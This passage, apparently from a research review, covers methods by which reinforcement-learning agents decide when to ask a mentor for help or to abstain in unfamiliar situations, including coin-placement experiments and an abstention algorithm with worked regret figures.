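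Two other methods looked for anomalies in the images or in the agent's latent representation of them. Asking for help at random times clearly beat the five methods based on uncertainty, and the two anomaly methods did only about as well as asking at random. Trinh and colleagues suspect that requests made at random times helped because they came early in the level, before the agent had made a mistake.

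To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues also trained policies on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask for help. A policy that saw the images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was not. A policy that saw only the agent's latent representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1% of steps) than when it was not (13.4%), and it asked mostly near ledges. They conclude that the representation probably leaves out the coin, which had not mattered while it was always at the far right.

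This is a serious problem for the familiarity rule. If the representation leaves out the coin, a level with a moved coin is almost no distance from an ordinary one, and the agent has no reason to ask for help. The same would happen with a hazard the agent had never needed to notice. The experiment did not measure harm, though, since missing the coin and hitting a monster both scored zero.

A larger comparison supports the result. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested 23 methods in 19 environments, with more than 2,600 trained policies. The agent had never worked with the expert before the test. It could hand over control to the expert and take it back, but each step under the expert's control reduced its score. No method was consistently best, and all scored far below a policy trained with access to the expert and the test environment. Danesh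 and colleagues attribute the gap to the simple kinds of rules available to the methods, so better rules for asking may well exist.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether an agent can detect unfamiliar conditions by comparing how likely each transition is forwards and backwards in time, but the comparison has so far given no advantage. The paper also warns that false alarms can teach operators to ignore alerts. A mentor who gets too many needless questions may likewise stop looking closely at the important ones.

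### Acting without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the agent either abstains and receives a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy and receives a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in one typical situation, and distance from that situation measures how unfamiliar another one is. The policy's reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

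An agent that acts on its first step whatever the situation can have an infinite expected loss if extreme situations are common enough. But if every situation is very far from the typical one, no method works. Acting might always be worth 1 or might be disastrous, and the agent can find out only by risking disaster, as in Heaven or Hell.

The algorithm therefore experiments only within a distance of $\ln T$ of the typical situation and abstains everywhere else. With $T$ = 10,000, $L$ = 1 and one dimension, this distance is 9.2, so a single attempt can lose at most a little over 9 points. The algorithm divides the region into about 400 intervals and stops acting in an interval once the results show that acting there does harm. If the noise in the rewards has a standard deviation of 1 and an unspecified constant is also 1, ruling out an interval takes about two attempts when its average reward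 is −5 and about 42 when it is −1.

The agent learns from its own damage, but only where the damage is limited. Plaut and colleagues suggested this kind of learning in 2025, giving the example of someone who becomes more careful about food after serious but non-fatal food poisoning. Inside the region, the algorithm makes little use of similarity because it learns about each interval separately, like the agent that had to fall into every pit. Liaw and Plaut note that sharing results between neighbouring intervals could improve it.

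Regret is provably sublinear when situations come independently from a fixed distribution, but the rate again gets much worse in high dimensions. The agent must also always have a safe way to do nothing, which a helicopter in flight lacks. Because the region grows with $T$, an agent that will run for longer accepts larger single losses. This makes sense when later rewards can offset the loss, but a destroyed robot can't collect later rewards.
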